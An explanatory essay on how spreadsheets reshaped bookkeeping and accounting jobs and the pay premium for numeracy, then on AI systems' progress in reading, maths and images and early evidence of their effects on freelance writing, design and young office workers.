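Bookkeeping clerks lasted longer. The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* describes how they filled in rows and columns across two facing pages of a ledger, the original "spreadsheet". Results from several of these pages fed into larger master sheets, so changing one figure could mean hours of work with a pencil, rubber and calculator. VisiCalc, the first modern electronic spreadsheet program, went on sale on 17 October 1979 and recalculated the figures automatically. According to the Journal of Accountancy, accountants gave up their paper pads only when a rival program, Lotus 1-2-3, arrived a few years later.

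Growth in this kind of clerical work had slowed before then. In the 1970s, as electronic calculators spread through offices, the number of Americans processing financial records rose by only 8%, while clerical jobs as a whole grew by about 30%. Official US employment figures cover the years in which spreadsheets became common:

| Occupation | 1983 | 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | 1,105,000 | 1,616,000 | up 46% |
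| Financial managers | 357,000 | 705,000 | up 97% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,970,000 | 1,726,000 | down 12% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 192,000 | 146,000 | down 24% |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 532,000 | 452,000 | down 15% |
| Data entry keyers | 311,000 | 711,000 | up 129% |
| All workers | 100.8 million | 131.5 million | up 30% |

Computers created some routine work too, since someone had to type in the data. But the main shift was from clerks to accountants and managers. The BBC cites a count by the podcast Planet Money, which found that the United States had 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and 600,000 more accountants than in 1980.

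Sneider, an accountant and the first registered owner of the spreadsheet program VisiCalc, explained its effect on his work in a broadcast on the American radio station WFAE (2015). The program did in seconds work that had taken a day, so clients began to ask him for more. They wanted to know what would happen if they hired more staff, charged a little less or borrowed money. Few people would have paid for a day's work to answer each question, but many would pay once the answer was cheap.

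In *Predicting AI job exposure*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans points out that new regulations, as well as automated calculation, led to a surge in the hiring of American accountants. He adds that job titles are unreliable over long periods. Accountants kept their title while their work changed. "Billing, posting and calculating machine operator" appeared in the statistics for about a decade, but some of those operators may have done much the same work under another title before and after.

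Autor and Thompson found that between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks became fewer but better paid. Stock and inventory clerks' pay fell, but their number grew by 175%, from 538,000 to 1.48 million. Autor and Thompson attribute the changes in both occupations to computers.

The timing fits accounting clerks better than inventory clerks. Official figures show fewer inventory clerks in 1998 than in 1983, so the growth must have come later, well after computers began keeping stock records. Warehouse expansion, or a change in how statisticians classify these jobs, could explain part of the growth.

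Many people still work as accounting clerks. Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks* puts their number at 1.17 million in 2024 and projects a fall of about 6% over ten years. Their average age is 49, so the occupation may be shrinking mainly because few young people enter it. Few of the clerks who lost their jobs probably became accountants, since that usually takes a degree.

### The pay premium for school maths

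Murnane, Willett and Levy (1995), in *The Growing Importance of Cognitive Skills in Wage Determination*, measured what employers paid for numeracy, which job counts do not show. They used two national samples of American high-school students, who graduated in 1972 and 1980 and took the same basic maths test in their final year. They compared the scores with hourly pay at age 24, in 1978 for the older group and 1986 for the younger. The first spreadsheet programs went on sale between 1978 and 1986.

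The effect of basic skills on pay had grown by 1986, for both men and women. A summary of Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Growing Importance of Cognitive Skills in Wage Determination* (1995) compares people who had mastered fractions, decimals and line graphs with those who understood them poorly. Both groups had gone straight from school to work. In 1988 dollars, the gap in hourly pay between them rose from $0.48 to $1.14 among men and from $0.78 to $1.48 among women. Over a year of full-time work, the men's gap grew from $960 to $2,280.

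Cheap calculators could already handle decimals in 1978, yet over the next eight years the premium for understanding decimals more than doubled for men and nearly doubled for women. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a skill loses its value once a machine can do its most basic step. These premiums are not returns per standard deviation, so they cannot be compared with the PIAAC estimates.

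Calculators and spreadsheets did not necessarily raise the premium for maths. The results for reading were similar, although slightly weaker, and no office machine of the 1980s could understand a written report. If the new machines had raised pay mainly by making numerate workers more productive, the premium for maths should have grown much larger than the premium for reading. Employers may instead have been paying more for what people learn at school in general. Because the two skills overlap, it is also hard to tell which of them employers were rewarding.

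The pay premium for education after high school rose for women between 1978 and 1986. Higher pay for these skills, which the women already had when they left high school, accounts for the whole increase.

The premium also took time to appear. Men's maths scores made no difference to their pay at age 20, which Murnane attributes to employers taking a while to reward skills. Pay in first jobs may therefore be a poor early sign of whether AI is changing the value of a skill.

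### Why cheaper calculation raised demand for analysis

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) later proposed a mechanism in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They divide tasks into routine ones, which follow explicit rules, and nonroutine ones, for which nobody can write down the rules in full. Computers substitute for people in routine tasks such as calculation and record-keeping, and make people more productive in nonroutine tasks such as medical diagnosis, hypothesis testing, persuasion and legal writing.

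The model behind this is short:

output = (L + C)^(1−β) × N^β

L is routine work done by people, C is routine work done by computers, and N is nonroutine work. β is between 0 and 1 and measures how much nonroutine work matters to output. L and C are added because a computer's calculations are as good as a clerk's, so employers will not pay a clerk more than the computer costs for the same amount of work. N multiplies the total, so an hour of analysis is worth more when there are more calculations to analyse.

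If β is 0.5 and the price of computing halves, the pay for a given amount of routine work also halves, and the pay for the same amount of nonroutine work doubles. Some workers then switch from routine to nonroutine work, but how much they gain depends on how good they are at nonroutine work.

To test the model, Autor and colleagues used ratings that US Department of Labor examiners had given to more than 12,000 occupations. They measured nonroutine analytic work by the level of mathematical reasoning a job requires, which is close to a direct measure of the demand for numeracy. They ranked jobs against those of 1960, when the average was 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the average for analytic work rose from 51.9 to 58.7, while the average for routine cognitive work fell from 53.1 to 44.4.

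Most of this change was in women's jobs. The average maths requirement of women's work rose from 41.8 to 58.0, while that of men's work rose from 56.4 to 59.3. This fits Parsons and Bynner's suggestion that poor numeracy harmed British women because the office jobs open to them increasingly involved accounts and computers.

Industries that took up computers fastest also moved furthest from routine to analytic work. In the 1960s, before most workplaces had computers, there was no statistically significant difference in this shift between the same industries and others, which suggests that the later link did not just continue an older trend. But computers were far from the whole cause. Differences in computer use explain only about 4% of the variation between industries in the growth of analytic work during the 1990s, and jobs that required more maths were already becoming more common in the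 1960s.

Work that involved managing and dealing with people grew even more than analytic work, by 11.5 points between 1970 and 1998. Deming (2015) found in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* that employment and pay in the United States had grown most since 1980 in jobs that require both high cognitive and high social skills. An accountant needs both to answer a client's questions about borrowing or hiring, so some of the reward that seems to come from numeracy may come from combining it with social skills.

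### A possible decline in Britain

In Britain, by contrast, Vignoles and colleagues estimated that the coefficient on numeracy fell from 0.150 in 1995 to 0.084 in 2004, comparing two birth cohorts in their thirties. The coefficient on literacy hardly changed, from 0.109 to 0.114.

The paper reports that the fall in the numeracy estimate was not statistically significant, but the result is borderline. The two estimates have standard errors of 0.026 and 0.015, so the difference between them, 0.066, is about 2.2 times its own standard error. Economists usually treat anything above about 2 as significant. However, the equation also includes the square of each score, and the coefficient on squared numeracy rose slightly, which offsets a little of the fall for people with above-average scores.

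If the return to numeracy really fell, the reason may be that more people with adequate numeracy were competing for the same jobs. The share below Level 1 in numeracy was 48% in the older cohort and 39% in the younger. But the share for literacy fell proportionately more, from 19% to 8%, and the return to literacy held up. The 2004 tests also had fewer questions and were less reliable, which tends to lower estimated returns, but this should have affected literacy too.

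Automation may also have caused the fall in the return to numeracy, but the timing gives little reason to blame calculators or spreadsheets, which were common in British offices well before 1995. The fall does not seem to have lasted, since numeracy had a larger return than literacy in the United Kingdom's data from Cycle 1 of PIAAC. The British figures are a reason to doubt that automating calculation steadily raises the value of numeracy, but they are weak evidence that automation lowers it.

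### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

Calculation is only one step in most work with numbers. To work out whether she can afford another assistant, a shopkeeper has to decide which costs and sales matter, find the figures, choose a formula, do the calculation and judge whether the answer makes sense. A calculator does only the calculation. A spreadsheet can repeat it hundreds of times, but a person still has to write the formulas.

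A spreadsheet calculates just as quickly when its formula is wrong. The BBC describes how the bank JP Morgan lost $6 billion, partly because a spreadsheet divided a measure of risk by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risks look half as large as they were. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff left several countries out of an influential paper because their spreadsheet selection was five cells too short, a mistake that a graduate student found. Automated calculation made noticing such errors more valuable, though highly numerate people do not always notice them.

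Numeracy kept its value largely because it includes much more than arithmetic. PIAAC's "Wallpaper" question, for example, gives test-takers a calculator. None of these studies measures what employers pay for quick and accurate addition alone, but that skill has probably lost most of its value, as the decline in bookkeeping jobs suggests.

Language models can do several of the other steps. A shopkeeper can describe her problem in ordinary words, and a current language model can choose a method, write the formulas, calculate the answer and comment on whether it is plausible. In Autor and colleagues' model, this would add a machine to N as well as to L. Employers would then pay people no more for analysis than they would pay for AI that did it equally well. In the earlier example, cheaper computing doubled the pay for nonroutine work only because machines could not do that work.

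Autor and colleagues recognised that their predictions depended on the computers of the time. They wrote in 2003 that very few computer technologies could draw inferences from models, solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments. They expected computers to replace calculation but complement legal writing, because programmers could write down the rules only for calculation. Language models learn from examples and do not need such rules, so this reasoning no longer gives grounds to think that writing is safer than arithmetic.

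The extra demand for answers may also bypass accountants. In the 1980s, a client took a "what if" question to an accountant because the accountant had the spreadsheet and knew how to use it. A client can now ask a language model, so people could ask far more of these questions without hiring more accountants.

Evans is sceptical of all such forecasts. A ranking of occupations by their exposure to computers in the 1970s would have put accountants near the top, yet their number grew for decades. He is right that exposure was a bad guide in that case. But accountants prospered while machines did the sums and people did the analysis, so their history is a weaker guide to the effects of machines that do both.

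Early evidence suggests that generative AI is changing accounting much as the spreadsheet did. Murray (2025) describes a study in which Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie found that accountants who use generative AI support more clients and finish the monthly accounts sooner. Whether firms then need more accountants or fewer depends on how much more work clients bring them.

Beginners may be in a different position from experienced staff. Justin Judd, the finance chief of the software company BambooHR, says in Fortune (2026) that junior analysts and accountants used to have a fairly clear role, which was to enter data, build basic models and prepare the spreadsheets that senior colleagues analysed. He thinks that as AI spreads, new recruits and their managers expect different things of the job, and that this is probably one reason recruits leave. Spreadsheets had given junior staff a lot of practice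 in setting up problems. If AI builds the models, they will get less practice and may find it harder to learn to recognise a wrong result.

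## How well AI reads, calculates and draws

People using spreadsheets still had to read the documents, set up the problem and judge the result. Language models can now do much of that work too. They could read well several years before they could reliably solve school maths problems. By 2026 they had largely caught up in maths, at least when the questions were neatly written out, though figures in an office seldom are.

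### Expert ratings on the PIAAC questions

For the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), computer scientists estimated that AI could answer about 80% of PIAAC's literacy questions and two-thirds of its numeracy questions. They made these estimates in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so the figures describe earlier AI systems.

The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills* describes how 11 experts judged whether AI could answer 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions from the survey. No AI system took the test. The experts rated each question from 0%, if confident that AI could not answer it, to 100%, if confident that it could. The OECD told them to imagine a research team with $1 million and one year to adapt existing techniques to the test. They then saw how their ratings compared with the group's average, discussed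 the differences online and could change their answers. They disagreed so much about numeracy that the OECD asked four specialists in mathematical reasoning to rate those questions as well.

To combine the ratings, the OECD counted 75% and 100% as a yes and 0% and 25% as a no, and ignored the "maybes". AI could answer a question, by this method, if more than half of the remaining experts said yes. A vote of six to four therefore counted as much as a unanimous one. The OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* gives the results by difficulty:

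| Difficulty of question | Literacy: AI | Literacy: average adult | Numeracy: AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 100% | 90% | 67% |
| Level 2 | 93% | 68% | 75% |
| Level 3 | about 70% | 43% | 63% |
| Level 4 and above | 70% | 20% | 40% |

The average adult would get 50% of the literacy questions and 57% of the numeracy questions right over the whole test, according to the OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*. Adults therefore do slightly better on the numeracy questions, while the experts expected AI to do worse on them. The gap between adults and AI was widest on the simplest numeracy questions, where an adult at Level 2 would get 89% right and AI only 67%. These questions involve tasks such as counting or recognising a common type of graph, and the experts agreed that AI still had difficulty with charts and images.

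The numeracy figure is much less reliable than the literacy one. On the average literacy question, 78% of the experts who gave a clear answer backed the majority view, compared with 62% in numeracy, where a single vote often decided the result. Five of the 15 experts thought AI could do at most a fifth of the numeracy test, and four thought it could do at least four-fifths. The published figure of two-thirds combines these opposing views and does not represent a shared opinion.

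One question that divided optimists and pessimists shows a salesperson's mileage logbook and asks what her employer owes her for the last trip. Answering it requires multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a daily allowance. Optimists argued that a system trained on enough similar tables could do this. Pessimists did not really dispute that, but they doubted that any single system could answer this question and all the others. Both groups largely agreed about the technology of the time, but they disagreed about whether a collection of narrow tools should count as numeracy.

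A 2016 panel had put AI's success in literacy at 55%, so the later ratings implied a rise of 25 percentage points in five years. The numeracy ratings fell over the same period. The OECD considers a real decline implausible and attributes the fall to its methods or to excessive optimism in 2016. The experts believed that AI's ability in numeracy had hardly changed, partly because few researchers or companies had worked on problems of this kind. They expected AI to be able to answer every question in both tests by 2026.

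The OECD has since turned to broader ratings. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes nine five-level scales for abilities such as language and reasoning. These ratings date from November 2024 and do not update the PIAAC figures, so checking the forecast requires results from tests that models have taken.

### How models did on real questions

The closest substitute for PIAAC is PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in reading, maths and science. In the OECD's *Putting AI to the test*, the language model GPT-3.5 correctly answered 35% of a set of PISA maths tasks in November 2022, and GPT-4 correctly answered 40% in March 2023. Students averaged 51%. Both models beat the average student in reading.

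The results were even more lopsided on tests that employers use to screen graduates. In *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests* (Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf, 2024), GPT-4 scored above the 90th percentile when it read short passages and decided whether statements about them were true. It did extremely poorly at completing series of numbers, and neither multiple-choice answers nor changes to the instructions helped much. An applicant who cheated with GPT-4 at the time would therefore have done well only on the reading test.

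By late 2025 most of this weakness had gone. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude models on 14 reading and 11 maths questions from PISA, in 43 languages. Averaged over all settings, GPT-5.1 got 95% right in reading and 82% in maths, and Claude got 98% and 85%.

Those averages understate how good the models were at maths, because they include runs with little or no reasoning before answering. Some of these runs for Claude also used a smaller model. At the highest reasoning setting, Claude answered 96.6% of all questions correctly, an average of 24.15 out of 25. Only 14 of the questions tested reading, so Claude must have averaged at least 10.15 out of 11 in maths, or 92%. The same calculation gives at least 90% for GPT-5.1. At that setting, therefore, each model's maths score was at most about ten points below its reading score.

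This is fairly close to what the OECD's panel had forecast for 2026, but the test was lenient. Sapenov and Savelka left out every question that needed an image or wasn't multiple choice. The questions are also public, so the models may have been trained on some of them.

*Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) tested models on Japan's national school exams, with images included. Scores were slightly higher in maths than in Japanese language. Models from 2025 averaged about 85% on multiple-choice maths questions, while the best score on multiple-choice Japanese language questions was 80%. Removing the images had mixed effects in both subjects, so the images do not clearly explain why the maths scores were lower than those on the text-only PISA questions. The exams and most of the models also differed.

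### From olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

AI progressed even faster in advanced mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* played down the result, because Google had announced in May that its model could solve an American olympiad problem rated harder than any of those five.

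FrontierMath, which has a longer record, consists of 350 original problems by experts, many of which could take a specialist hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). In 2025 about forty outstanding maths students and subject experts tried 23 of the problems in teams of four or five, with internet access and a limit of four and a half hours. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that o4-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model, beat the average team, but the teams' combined answers beat the model.

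The best AI score on FrontierMath, a maths benchmark, rose from 2% when forecasters made their predictions for 2025 to 40.7% by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. By September 2026 it had reached 94%, according to Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new maths preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

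On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Less than three years earlier, people had told Thiel that AI would need three to five years to solve every problem in the US Math Olympiad. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, starting from a simpler version of the problem, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

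### Why checkable answers helped

Language models first learn by predicting text, so nearly every sentence they process is an example of competent writing. Arithmetic is harder to learn from text because a particular calculation, such as 4,817 × 362, may never appear in it. Noever and McKee (2023), in *Numeracy from Literacy*, note that publicly available models from about eighteen months earlier, which were far smaller, could not do basic arithmetic.

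Developers closed much of the gap with reinforcement learning. Suppose the question is what an £80 coat costs after a 15% reduction. The model writes 16 attempts, each with its working. A program compares the final answers with the correct one, £68, and finds that five match. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that it is more likely to produce working like that in those five attempts, and moves on to the next question. Nobody has to read the attempts, so a developer can repeat the process millions of times.

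No program can mark a letter to an unhappy customer in the same way. People, or another model standing in for them, have to judge it, and two judges may disagree. A model can still learn to write good letters, but the feedback is slower and less consistent than in maths.

A correct final answer does not prove that the working was sound, since two mistakes can cancel out. Proofs allow a stricter check, because a program called Lean can test whether each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than people have ever written in that language. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checkers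 the next day, sooner than anyone could have read it.

AI can also learn to do work that has no checkable answers. By 2022, AI systems could write fluent prose and make convincing pictures because they had learned from an enormous number of examples, but they were not yet reliable at maths. This weakens the prediction that maths skills will lose their value first because AI masters checkable work first.

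The hardest tasks to train AI for are probably those with few public examples and no quick way to check the result. Much of the work with numbers inside a firm is like this, because the records are private and the effects of a bad decision may take months to appear.

### Numbers at work

An olympiad problem contains all the information the solver needs, and all of it is correct. At work, someone has to read the figures from a photographed invoice, a chart or a gauge, and some of them may be wrong. The OECD's experts made a similar distinction in 2021, when they considered the formal mathematics in PIAAC's numeracy questions easy to automate but thought the hard part was extracting it from words and pictures.

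AI had become much better at that extraction by 2025. In *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025), models marked 288 handwritten answers by pupils in Ghana to problems with fractions, percentages and basic algebra. The models had to read untidy handwriting, follow the working and decide whether the result was right. The best model was 95% accurate, close to the level of human markers. At the same accuracy, a firm that processed 1,000 handwritten invoices would get 50 wrong.

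A model that has the figures rarely has trouble with the arithmetic, because it can write a short program to do the sums exactly. Leif Weatherby, who directs New York University's Digital Theory Lab, gives an example in The Salt Lake Tribune's *A.I. is coming for the coders who made it*. One of his students had learned at school to write short programs to analyse spreadsheets. Now he gives the spreadsheets to ChatGPT, which is faster and leaves him almost nothing to do. Weatherby concludes that AI challenges numeracy as much as literacy, since thousands of office workers mainly reformat data and pull simple answers out of it. He offers no measurements, but spreadsheets had made the skill he describes, setting up a calculation for a machine, more valuable.

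Bookkeeping is more demanding than a single analysis because errors accumulate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shop records 400 transactions a month and an AI system enters 99.5% of them correctly. It will make about two mistakes a month, or 24 a year. Even at 99.95%, it will make two or three a year, and if the errors are independent of each other, it has only a 9% chance of a year without any. An exam score of 95% or 99% is therefore a poor guide to whether a system can keep a ledger right for a year, especially since a wrong balance, unlike a wrong exam answer, carries over into the next month.

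People make such mistakes too, and bookkeepers have long had ways to catch them. Comparing the ledger with the bank statement reveals a missing payment or a mistyped amount. A computer can do this check automatically, so developers could use it to train a model, as they do with maths problems. The comparison does not reveal that someone recorded a new oven as a repair, because the total is still right. Catching that error requires knowing what the shop bought and why.

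Noticing an implausible figure often takes the same kind of knowledge. If an invoice lists 12 boxes at £4.50 each and a total of £540, multiplication shows that the total should be £54. But if a café receives an invoice for 1,200 boxes at £4.50 each and a total of £5,400, the arithmetic is correct even though the order is absurdly large. A language model may well query it if it can see that the café normally orders 12. Without those records, however good it is at maths, it is less likely to notice the problem than a member of staff who knows how small the storeroom is.

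PIAAC's "Wallpaper" question, in which someone has typed a wrong value into a calculator, is closer to this kind of work than FrontierMath is. But test-takers know from the question that there is a mistake to find. Workers get no such warning, and a model trained mostly on problems with correct premises may have had little practice in checking them.

### Making pictures and interpreting them

A language model interprets a picture by converting it into the same kind of numerical code that it uses for words, and then answers questions about it in text. Many image models create a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step until what remains fits a written description. They learn to do this from huge numbers of captioned pictures.

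Interpretation is the ability that PIAAC also tests. Its numeracy test uses many charts, tables and maps, and some of its literacy questions include graphs. In 2021 the experts split evenly on several of these questions. One used a newspaper article with two bar charts, each ranking ten countries on a financial indicator. The test-taker had to pick the right chart and name the two countries whose values fell within a given range.

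Current language models can generally read a clearly labelled chart like that one, but they have had more trouble with pictures that follow no convention. *Seeing the Big Picture* also asked models to assess pupils' mathematical drawings, and all of them did considerably worse than on written arithmetic. Even when the models were given descriptions of the drawings written by people, their agreement with teachers was only about 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model had reached 0.90 on the written arithmetic. The models therefore had trouble judging what a drawing showed about a child's understanding, as well as making out what was on the page. These models were from 2025, and later ones may do better.

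Image models can now produce a photorealistic scene, a cartoon or a product mock-up from a sentence or two, include legible text, and change one detail on request without altering the rest. They are less dependable when a picture has to be exactly right. A bar chart from an image model may look professional but have bars of the wrong height, because the model generates a plausible image instead of plotting the data. For an accurate chart, it is safer to have a language model write a program that draws it from the data.

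AI-generated pictures replace work by illustrators, photographers and designers. PIAAC's literacy and numeracy tests don't measure drawing, page layout or colour choice, so a gifted illustrator could score at Level 1 in both. Economists cannot use the scores to estimate what the ability to draw was worth before image models arrived, or how much of that value is left.

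## What has happened to writing, numerical and image work since 2022

A good test score does not show that an AI system has changed anyone's job. Economists first rated occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up, and later compared those ratings with changes in jobs and pay. The clearest losses so far are in freelance writing and design, and among young Americans in office jobs. There is much less evidence on work with numbers.

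### Forecasts from 2023

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, scored American occupations for exposure to language models within months of ChatGPT's release, and many later studies use their scores. They started from O*NET, a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. They called a task directly exposed if a chatbot alone could do this, and exposed only with software if someone would first have to build a tool around the model or add an image generator.

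Eloundou and colleagues calculated three scores. The lowest, α, is the share of an occupation's tasks that are directly exposed. The highest, ζ, adds the tasks exposed with software, and β adds them at half weight. If two of an occupation's ten tasks are directly exposed and four are exposed with software, α is 0.2, β is 0.4 and ζ is 0.6. By β, 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with more than half exposed.

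Human raters gave interpreters and translators the highest α, the measure of exposure to a chatbot with no other tools, at 77%. Survey researchers followed at 75%, and poets, lyricists and creative writers at 69%. When the raters allowed for extra software, exposure reached 100% for mathematicians, tax preparers, financial quantitative analysts, and writers and authors. Numerical jobs therefore looked less exposed than writing jobs only when the chatbot had no other tools.

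The same pattern appears when exposure is broken down by skill. O*NET rates how important each skill is to an occupation, and Eloundou and colleagues put these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, the β of 0.47 for writing means that, among occupations that needed the other skills equally, exposure was 47 percentage points higher where writing mattered most than where it mattered least.

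| Importance of skill | Chatbot alone (α) | Software at half weight (β) | Software at full weight (ζ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Writing | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Programming | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Science | −0.11 | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Critical thinking | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.13 |

(The published table prints the ζ figures for reading and mathematics one row too high. They follow from the other two columns, because ζ = 2β − α.)

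With a chatbot alone, jobs that needed more mathematics were less exposed. Models have since largely caught up in mathematics, so the ζ column is probably the better guide to the present. In that column, jobs that need more mathematics are much more exposed, though the link is weaker than for reading or writing. The negative figures for science and critical thinking may be out of date for the same reason.

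These exposure scores are rough. Eloundou and colleagues and people who evaluated models for OpenAI rated the activities, often without knowing which occupation an activity belonged to. Barbers, for example, were rated as having fairly high exposure.

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, scored abilities instead of tasks. They used a survey in which online workers judged how far AI could help with each of 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning. An occupation scores high if it depends on the abilities AI can help with. The most exposed industries were legal services, which deal mainly in words, and securities and investments, which deal heavily in numbers. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. Felten and colleagues also produced scores for image generators, but none of their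 scores separates reading from calculating.

### Which jobs people use AI for

High exposure to AI does not guarantee that workers use it. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, finds that workers in exposed occupations use AI more, but describes the link as far from automatic.

Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. Programming was the largest use in February 2026, accounting for 35% of conversations on the company's website, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations, down from 24% three months earlier. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) still describes use as concentrated in a relatively small set of specialised tasks and occupations.

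In the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic estimated how much of each occupation's work Claude could do, allowing for how often it succeeds and how important each task is. The estimated share was large for some occupations, including data entry keyers. These figures may be too low, because people surveyed for Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) said AI could do more of their work than the usage data for their occupations suggested. Over 35% expected it to be able to do most of their work within a year.

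The index covers only one company's models, so it does not count an accountant's use of ChatGPT. It also cannot show what happened to the people who used to do the work. Someone who asks Claude to edit a letter might otherwise have paid an editor, asked a colleague or sent the letter as it was.

### Freelance writing, translation and images

Freelance platforms were a good place to look for early effects because clients there can stop buying work without dismissing anyone. Three studies of these platforms used a difference-in-differences design, which compared the change in affected work after a new AI system came out with the change in other work over the same period. This removes the influence of anything that affects the whole platform equally, such as a weak economy.

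Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people who offered writing, editing and proofreading got 2% fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less affected occupations, and earned 5.2% less. After the image models DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022, people who offered design, art and other image work got 2.1% fewer jobs and also earned 5.2% less. The average freelancer in the study made about $200 a month on the platform, so 5.2% is about $10.

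In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) studied a sample of more than 1.2 million jobs that clients advertised on another large platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They compared writing, coding and image work with a comparison group of data entry, audio and video work. Advertisements for writing fell by 30% relative to the comparison group.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than three million job advertisements from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 narrow kinds of work. They used a language model, with human checks, to label each kind as replaceable by ChatGPT, complementary to it or unaffected. Advertisements for replaceable work fell by 25% relative to those for unaffected work.

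| Kind of work | Measure | Change relative to comparison group | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | Earnings per freelancer | down 5.2% | Hui and colleagues |
| Design, art and images | Earnings per freelancer | down 5.2% | Hui and colleagues |
| Writing | Jobs advertised | down 30% | Demirci and colleagues |
| Software, websites and apps | Jobs advertised | down 21% | Demirci and colleagues |
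| Engineering | Jobs advertised | down 10% | Demirci and colleagues |
| Graphic design | Jobs advertised | down 18% | Demirci and colleagues |
| 3D modelling | Jobs advertised | down 16% | Demirci and colleagues |
| "About Us" pages | Jobs advertised | down 59% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| Property descriptions | Jobs advertised | down 52% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| Translation, Western European languages | Jobs advertised | down 23% | Teutloff and colleagues |
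| Machine learning | Jobs advertised | up 24% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| AI chatbots | Jobs advertised | up 179% | Teutloff and colleagues |

Hui and colleagues found much smaller losses, partly because they measured freelancers' earnings rather than job advertisements. Their data covered only freelancers who still had an active profile in April 2023. If some writers had given up and closed their accounts, those who stayed had less competition, and their earnings understate the fall in demand. Demirci and colleagues counted advertisements, which can overstate the fall because as few as a quarter of them led to a hire. They also followed the market for three months longer.

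The losses came quickly. Advertisements for writing work fell more than those for image work, but earnings fell equally for both. Demirci and colleagues provide some evidence that ChatGPT was the cause, because demand fell further for the kinds of work that people more often searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT".

Hui and colleagues compared freelancers by past ratings, earnings, experience and hourly rate, and found no sign that the better ones lost less. If anything, the top freelancers lost more. The pattern may differ among designers. Teutloff and colleagues cite research by Lysyakov and Viswanathan on a design platform, which found that weaker designers left after image models arrived, while stronger ones moved to more complex work.

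These percentages are a poor guide to what happened to salaried writers and illustrators. Teutloff and colleagues found that the decline was concentrated in jobs of one to three weeks. A company that needs a third less copy can buy less from freelancers, but it cannot easily cut a staff writer's hours by a third. All three studies also end in 2023, so they cover only the first generation of these tools.

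### Young workers in the United States

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for effects on ordinary employees in records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. They estimated that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in AI-exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated the study under the same title with data to June 2026.

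The update follows a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by their β scores. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The 16% in the earlier version came from a different method, so it is not directly comparable with these figures.

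Older workers had no comparable gap. There was also no sign of mass unemployment: total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations.

The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them. Departures also fell, by at least as much in exposed jobs as in others. Base pay grew at a similar rate in exposed and less exposed jobs, although the data leave out bonuses and overtime. AI exposure therefore seems to affect the employability of people looking for a first job, but not yet their pay.

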